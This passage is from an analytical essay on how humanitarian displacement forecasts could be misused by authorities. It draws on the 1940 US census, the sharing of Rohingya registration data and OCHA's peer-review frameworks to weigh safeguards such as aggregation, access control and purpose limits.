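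Forecasting requires recent news, so even someone who runs a model privately might reveal what they are looking for to the company that supplies their online searches. A government could avoid this by downloading news in bulk from public databases such as GDELT, which the EUMigraTool also used.

### What private data still adds

An AI forecaster can search public reports but cannot read an aid agency's internal records. UNHCR (2026), for example, used its own refugee registration records to model displacement in 25 African countries. The World Bank describes a model that uses more than 90 variables to predict arrivals in Uganda four to six months ahead. Its developers tested it against UNHCR's daily counts, from 2014 to 2023, of refugees from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

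Outsiders could find many of those variables, including conflict, food prices and climate, in public sources. They would probably have more trouble getting daily counts or detailed registration records. An agency could measure what its records add by running its model with and without them. If the forecasts were much worse without the records, protecting them would be more useful than hiding a forecast that an AI system could approximate.

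Governments have private data too, such as records of border crossings and reports from informers. A government that put these into an open-weight model could get better forecasts than the aid agency has, even without seeing the agency's forecasts.

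## Which safeguards work against which use

Putting an aid agency's forecast behind a password does little to stop misuse by a government that can make its own. Whether a safeguard protects anyone therefore depends on what the person who might cause harm already knows and how much detail they would need to cause it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who held the information | Who acted on it | Detail that mattered | Safeguard tried |
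|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger classifications in Ethiopia, Yemen and Sudan | Analysts and authorities | Authorities that blocked surveys or pressed for a different result | Survey data on food, malnutrition and deaths | Independent review and publication |
| Gaza food calculation, 2008 | Israel's defence ministry | Officials checking a quota | Food needs of the whole territory | None; a court later ordered its release |
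| Satellite warnings in Sudan | Everyone | Possibly rebels | Positions of troops and roads | Publicity |
| Air-strike alerts in Syria | Everyone under the flight path | Civilians and hospital staff | A place and a few minutes' notice | Maps and analysis only for selected users |
| UN list of hospitals in Syria | The UN, aid groups and foreign forces | Allegedly Russian and Syrian forces | Exact coordinates | Purpose limitation |
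| VIEWS | Everyone | Governments and aid agencies, for planning | Countries and large map squares | Aggregation and public data |
| Danish Refugee Council's local forecasts | The council and chosen partners | Aid workers | Districts | Separate decisions for each place |
| EU asylum agency's route reports | Asylum, police, border and aid agencies | Greek police, by one official's claim | Route and language group | Removal of names, then a regulator's ban |
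| EUMigraTool | Approved aid groups | Aid groups testing it | Monthly totals by country | Access control |
| EU asylum agency's Iran scenario | Everyone | Nobody known | Iran's population | A warning that it was speculative |
| AI forecasters | Anyone who asks | No coercive user known | Whatever the user chooses | Company rules |

Hiding the results would not have helped in Ethiopia, Yemen or Sudan, because authorities there interfered before any results existed. It would not have helped in Gaza either, because officials had made the calculation themselves.

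Fine geographic detail mattered most when the possible harm depended on finding a particular place, such as a hospital or a garrison. It mattered much less when an authority controlled a whole territory, as in Gaza, where officials could limit food using one figure for the entire population.

None of these cases proves that anyone used a humanitarian forecast to stop, starve or attack the people it concerned. The 1940 US census and the registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh provide some of the best evidence on how safeguards fail, though both involved records of people rather than forecasts.

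### What aggregation can and cannot hide

Suppose 4,000 people are likely to flee across a border next month. One of the five crossings will receive 70% of them, and the other four will share the rest equally. A forecaster can publish the numbers for each crossing or only the total.

A commander with one patrol and the full forecast will send it to the busy crossing, where it will meet 2,800 people. A commander who knows only the total has to guess. One time in five the patrol will meet 2,800 people, and otherwise it will meet 300, so the average is:

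0.2 × 2,800 + 0.8 × 300 = 800

Aggregation therefore keeps an average of 2,000 people away from the patrol, and the relief planner still knows to prepare for 4,000.

If the planner divides the supplies equally, each crossing will get enough for 800 people, leaving the busy one 2,000 rations short and each of the others with 500 too many. A central depot solves this if trucks can reach any crossing soon after people begin to arrive.

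The protection also depends on how many patrols the commander has:

| Patrols | People met, with the full forecast | People met on average, with only the total | People spared by aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 3,400 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,700 | 3,200 | 500 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

Aggregating the forecast doesn't protect anyone if the authority closes the whole border. The closure stops all 4,000 people, and the authority doesn't need a forecast to impose it. The authority may still want a number to justify the closure, and the total is the most useful part of the forecast for that purpose.

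Other sources of information also weaken the protection. If scouts or an AI forecaster could identify the busy crossing 60% of the time, a single patrol without the agency's detailed forecast would meet an average of 1,800 people, so aggregation would spare 1,000 people instead of 2,000.

Some forecasters already publish at a resolution too coarse to identify the busy crossing. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly predictions of violent events by province, for each of the next six four-week periods. All five crossings could lie in one province. But coarser maps don't protect a group that is still named in the forecast.

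### The census and the removal of Japanese Americans

In 1942 the US army began removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government eventually held about 120,000 people in camps. The Census Bureau helped by telling the army how many of them lived in each area.

The US Census Bureau had asked about race in its 1940 census. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it was compiling information on where Japanese Americans lived, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*. In late February 1942, one of its senior officials joined the army's headquarters in San Francisco. In a report quoted in Raymond Okamura's *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, the War Department called the census the "most important single source of information" before the removal of Japanese Americans. It also wrote that the Bureau's special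 tabulations became "the basis for the general evacuation and relocation plan".

The War Department's *Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast* (1943) reproduces some of these tables. They count individuals and heads of families in each county, divided into citizens and aliens, and contain no names. Los Angeles County had 36,866 people of Japanese ancestry, including 8,068 heads of families. Other tables covered age, occupation and farms, and the army's statistical bulletins gave figures for subdivisions of counties. In 2000 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the Bureau had also released figures for individual city blocks, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*.

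Because the army wanted to remove everyone in the group, it could use counts to plan transport and camps without knowing who lived at which address. The government might well have carried out the removal without the census, though probably more slowly. But the tabulations are strong evidence that figures without names can help an authority act against a whole group.

The Bureau did hand over names later, in August 1943, when it took seven days to give the Secret Service a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The researchers found no record of a similar list for the West Coast. The Bureau had already apologised in 2000 for sharing the aggregate data.

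This is a reason for forecasters to consider removing the name of an ethnic group before blurring the map. Four thousand people need the same amount of food whatever their ethnicity, although a clinic may need to know which languages they speak.

Humanitarian guidance deals better with the identification of individuals than with this kind of group harm. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data offers a note on statistical disclosure control, a set of methods for making people in a dataset harder to identify. These methods could have hidden the census count of one person of Japanese ancestry in Apache County, Arizona, but not the count of 36,866 in Los Angeles County.

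The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) handbook on data protection in humanitarian action also concentrates on personal data. Guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum of UN and other aid organisations, covers non-personal data too, and encourages agencies in each country to agree on which data are sensitive and how to share them. Agencies could use such an agreement to restrict a displacement forecast that doesn't identify anyone.

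### Who gets access

Restricting access to forecasts works better against poorly informed outsiders than against the host government, which can also make an agency's work impossible. Ethiopia expelled senior UN officials after the dispute over hunger in Tigray, so an agency that refuses to share a forecast with the host government has reason to fear retaliation.

Vetting reduces the risk from each user, but the number of users matters too. Suppose each approved organisation independently has a 3% chance of leaking a forecast during a year. With five organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 14%. With 20, it is 46%:

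1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

The five approved organisations would probably be large ones. A small local charity may have no data protection officer and nobody with time to complete the application. *Seeing is Predicting* (2022), a University of Oxford report, warns that anticipatory action based on data can amplify inequalities between marginalised groups and decision-makers. Vetting that favours large organisations could widen those inequalities further.

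Tiered access can reduce the problem. In the border example, an agency could publish the total and give the figures for each crossing only to teams that run relief depots. Those teams could brief local groups in person, so a village committee would not need an account or a reliable internet connection.

If an agency delays publishing forecasts so that outsiders can check only old ones, the right delay depends on how long the information stays dangerous. Last month's figures for each crossing may be harmless if the fighting has moved, but not if families use the same road every dry season.

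Logs and revocation work only after something has gone wrong. An agency can record who opened a forecast, and can make copies traceable by giving one recipient a figure of 2,790 and another 2,810, but it has to see a leaked copy to trace it. It can then refuse future forecasts to the recipient of that copy. This penalty matters if forecasts come out every week and quickly go out of date, but it has almost no effect if the forecast is a list of buildings, which stays useful for longer.

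### OCHA's peer review of forecasting models

An agency should consider misuse before it decides who gets access. It could do so during OCHA's voluntary peer review of forecasting models, but that review has mostly focused on error.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019), a draft for consultation, includes an "ethical matrix". Its rows list people and organisations with a stake in the model, including the affected population, donors and the host government. Its columns list concerns: inaccuracy, false positives, false negatives, transparency, gaming and bias. A reviewer colours each cell to mark the consequences as good, worrisome or bad.

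There is no column for coercive use, but a reviewer could use the blank one for it. A separate question is whether the developers have prevented reidentification of individuals or vulnerable groups. Another checklist includes a question about whether the model's output is consistent with the host government's policy. That makes sense for a drought, but it could be dangerous if the government's policy is to keep food away from part of the population.

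The later version of the Centre for Humanitarian Data's peer review framework has five steps: a description of the model, a technical review, an implementation plan, an ethical review and a final report. *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics* explains that the ethical review should address risks from the model's "potential limitations and failures". A reviewer who followed these instructions closely could miss the risk of an accurate forecast reaching people who would misuse it, because that is not a failure of the model.

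The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model initially went through only the first two steps. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* explains that nobody could evaluate the ethical risks yet, because the council had not decided what actions the model would lead to. Waiting for that decision is reasonable when judging how much harm a false alarm would do. It makes less sense for misuse, because a border force can use a forecast before an aid agency has decided what to do with it.

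Even a good review has limited force. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), based on workshops with the Centre's staff, found that reviewers volunteered in their spare time and that agencies might leave out information that reflected badly on them. Agencies did not have to make the changes reviewers recommended, and under the 2019 draft they made the final decision on whether to publish the results.

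The matrix would be more useful with a column for harm that could occur if the forecast is right. Donors could make funding conditional on a completed review, which would give agencies a reason to respond to criticism but add to the burden on small organisations.

### Purpose limitation and the Rohingya records

A purpose rule needs someone who can detect a breach and punish it. The EDPS could do both when it banned the EU asylum agency's monitoring, and the agency could challenge the decision in court. No regulator had comparable power over Bangladesh when its government sent information about Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled.

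In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the Rohingya refugees. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card", which gave access to food, health care and other aid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar reportedly approved about 42,000 people.

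Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. All but one said they had believed the registration was only for aid and for counting people. One man said he found a box on his English-language receipt that allowed the authorities to share his data with Myanmar. Someone had marked it "yes" without asking him. Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and all 21 hid in other camps because they feared Bangladesh would force them to return.

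UNHCR denied wrongdoing in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). It said that staff asked separately for permission to share data with Myanmar, explained the choice in the refugees' own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. UNHCR also said that families who refused received the same aid as everyone else.

Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how many of the 830,000 people agreed. A count of refusals would have been good evidence that people felt free to refuse, but UNHCR did not give Human Rights Watch one. UNHCR also acknowledged that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees understand. Human Rights Watch's account of the confusion is therefore convincing, even if staff did ask many families whether they agreed. The only interviewee who remembered being asked said he had felt unable to refuse because he needed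 the card.

The transfer of the data and the fear it caused are well documented, but there is no well-documented case of it leading to a forced return. As of June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back to Myanmar. An aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to force people onto buses in November 2018. But UNHCR said joint registration data was not added to the lists until 2019, so that attempt probably relied on other records.

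Bangladesh may not have broken a rule limiting the data to its stated purposes. UNHCR says that establishing the refugees' right to return was one of the purposes of the registration from the start. The problem was that UNHCR had agreed to combine this with registration for aid. Its own handbook warned against linking registration with voluntary return, because refugees might think they had to sign up for one to get the other. UNHCR argued that the warning did not apply to checks on eligibility.

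If Bangladesh had broken the agreement, the refugees would have struggled to find out, because UNHCR would not release the text without the government's permission. UNHCR could have protested or stopped sharing data, but it could hardly have abandoned about 880,000 refugees who needed its help.

Human Rights Watch recommended collecting data for aid and for return separately, with a strict barrier between the databases. This is the most useful of its proposals, because a government cannot pass on information that is not in the records it receives. Human Rights Watch also wanted independently supervised impact assessments before any data collection, and asked donors to require yearly audits. UNHCR had carried out several risk assessments, but not the full assessment that Human Rights Watch believed UNHCR's policy required.

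The US census also had a purpose rule. The law allowed only statistical uses of census information and banned using it "to the detriment" of the people it concerned. Okamura argued that the government had broken this law on a massive scale. Vincent Barabba, the Census Bureau's director in 1980, replied that the ban did not cover aggregate statistics. No court had settled the question, and nobody faced charges. The attorney general, who would have had to prosecute, was part of the government that ordered the removal.

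Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records in March 1942, after most of the planning was done. Okamura proposed giving the federal courts physical custody of records that identified people, so that a president could not simply order an agency to release them. Aid agencies can similarly store sensitive records in another country, as Hala did when it processed its observers' reports outside Syria.

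Purpose rules are more practical in contracts with companies than in agreements with governments, because an agency can replace a supplier that breaks its contract but not the government of the country where it works. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI Framework* recommends that humanitarian organisations use contracts that let them audit an AI supplier, learn when a model changes and leave the agreement. It also lists repurposing as a risk that can develop once an AI system is in use.

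### Duties on the people who act

Laws can prohibit harmful acts without regulating forecasts. International law already forbids states from returning refugees to a country where their lives or freedom would be in danger. The ban applies whether an official used an agency's forecast, asked an AI system or guessed. Outsiders can also see a closed crossing or interview people whom guards turned back, but they cannot see what a government asks an open-weight model on its own computers.

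Such bans also matter when an authority closes a whole border, because aggregation and access control offer no protection in that case. But bans are hard to enforce. International law protected Syria's hospitals, and attackers still bombed them. A ban gives courts and other governments grounds to act against a state, but it does not make them act.

A duty on users doesn't remove the forecaster's responsibility either. Barabba wrote that "statistics can be used in opposite ways" after their release, and that judging those uses went far beyond the Census Bureau's responsibility. That defence is fair when a stranger misuses a published table years later, but poor when the statistician's office has sent an official to help the army plan. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest that negligence law could help here, since its test is whether a forecaster took reasonable precautions against harm.

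Aid commitments oblige the people who are supposed to help. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Science* reports that CERF has released more than $100 million since 2020 under triggers that the Centre and OCHA's offices developed. In Niger, a drought trigger can release money up to six months before the rainy season, according to *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, 2023).

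These commitments can reduce a border force's advantage in speed, though they do not stop it from acting. If money and supplies agreed in advance cut a relief convoy's loading time from six weeks to five days, a week's notice would help the convoy as well as the soldiers.

An agency could also share a detailed forecast only with governments that promise to open registration desks once arrivals reach a certain number. The agency could easily check whether a government had opened the desks, and withhold the next forecast if it had not. But linking benefits to a number gives people a reason to manipulate that number, as the Houthi authorities allegedly did with hunger data in 2023.

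The people a forecast concerns should usually hear it first, but this protects them only if they can use the extra time. If families need five days to reach a border and a patrol needs two, for example, the families will arrive first only if they get the forecast more than three days before the patrol does.

A radio broadcast would not give them one, because the commander could listen too. Trusted local people could pass on the warning more quietly, though it would reach fewer families and might still leak. Agencies should settle these questions with the community before they have a forecast to share. The CDAC Network framework requires organisations to involve affected communities at every stage of an AI project, and those communities may know which details would put them in danger.

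### Questions for a release decision

Suppose a charity has made the forecast in the border example. The 4,000 people belong to a persecuted minority. The neighbouring country's border is open, but its police have sometimes turned people back and have one patrol to spare. The charity has a depot within a day's drive of all five crossings. It could ask these questions in order:

1. If the forecast is right, who could use it against these people, and how? The police could send their patrol to the busy crossing. If the charity could find no plausible threat, it could publish everything.

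2. What do they know already? The charity asks several AI forecasters which crossing will be busiest, and they disagree. Local contacts think the police don't know either. Keeping the answer private may therefore protect people.

3. What detail does the harmful act need that the protective one does not? The patrol needs to know the crossing. The depot can serve all five, so most relief planners need only the total. They do not need the name of the minority.

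4. Who would be worse off if the charity withheld that detail? A small clinic at the busy crossing would run out of water. The charity should tell its staff directly and help them prepare without drawing attention to the place.

5. Can the people at risk use a warning? They can if they hear it early enough and the road is safe. Community leaders should decide with the charity how to pass it on, and should hear it before any government does.

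6. Who would notice misuse, and what could they do about it? Monitors at the crossings could report that police were turning people back, but the charity could not punish the police. It should therefore give the government only the total, and offer more detail if the government first commits to keeping the crossings open.

7. What would change the decision? The charity should review it every week, and immediately if the police receive more patrols or the government threatens to close the border.

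In this example, the charity should first warn the community, then publish the total without naming the minority and share the figures for each crossing with the clinic and the depot team. If the government then closed the whole border, hiding the busy crossing from the police would no longer protect anyone. Other aid agencies might need to know about the crossing, because 2,800 people could be stranded there without water. Before telling the agencies, the charity would have to return to the first question, because a crowd at a closed gate would be an easy target for pursuers.
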